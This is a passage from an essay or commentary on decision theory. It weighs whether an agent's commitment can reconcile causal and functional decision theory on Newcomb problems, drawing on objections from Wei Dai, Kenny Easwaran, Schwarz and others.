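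Wei Dai objected to the proposal because, if functional theorists concede that their agent is forcing herself to be irrational, they have lost the dispute over what "rational" means. He would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for choices and one for commitments. He also said that he prefers a different view and offers the reframing mainly to make disagreements easier to discuss.

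Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who has written on the classification of Newcomb problems, drew a similar distinction in a comment on Schmied's essay. He thinks CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. He compares this to the conflict between act utilitarianism, which assesses each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which assesses the rules people follow. Causal theorists can easily accept this distinction, since they already distinguish the disposition worth cultivating from the act worth choosing.

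Functional theorists would lose more by accepting that the theories answer different questions. A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, says that FDT evaluates the output of a fixed algorithm, which the agent is determining as she thinks, rather than algorithms she could swap for others. Schwarz, a critic of FDT, also reads Yudkowsky and Soares as making a claim about the choice itself. He takes them to hold that we should judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and so that a person who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box has chosen rationally. Schwarz thinks she has chosen irrationally, though she ends up rich. Distinguishing the two questions doesn't settle this disagreement, because both sides are answering the question about the choice.

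The commitment also fails to reproduce FDT exactly. The same commenter points out that a causal agent will choose her commitment by its effects from that moment on. If she commits at noon and a predictor scanned her at eleven, she would lose $1,000 and gain nothing by committing to take one box in his game, so she excludes his game from the commitment. Under FDT, she should take one box whether the scan came before or after she committed. Schmied replies that nobody has yet predicted human beings accurately enough for this to matter. That may well be true, but then the agreement between the theories depends on how accurate predictors are, and the theories would diverge for an agent whom a good enough predictor had scanned before she committed.

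A commitment also doesn't help a causal agent against a twin whose code has a separate origin. Schmied recognises this and treats the choice between causal, evidential and logical dependence as a separate matter. Making a commitment can move an agent from the updateful half of the table of six theories to the updateless half, but the disagreements within each half remain.

The remaining question is whether an agent has reason to keep a commitment once keeping it no longer serves her. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines several arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some defend a refusal to reconsider. Others rely on the difference between assessing acts and assessing ways of deliberating. Their conclusion is that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it requires an act one would rather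 not perform. An argument of the second kind would justify moving the decision node, because it explains why a policy's value should carry over to the acts that follow from it. But it is an argument about rationality, and someone who rejects it can accept every graph and figure in the recasting and still take both boxes.
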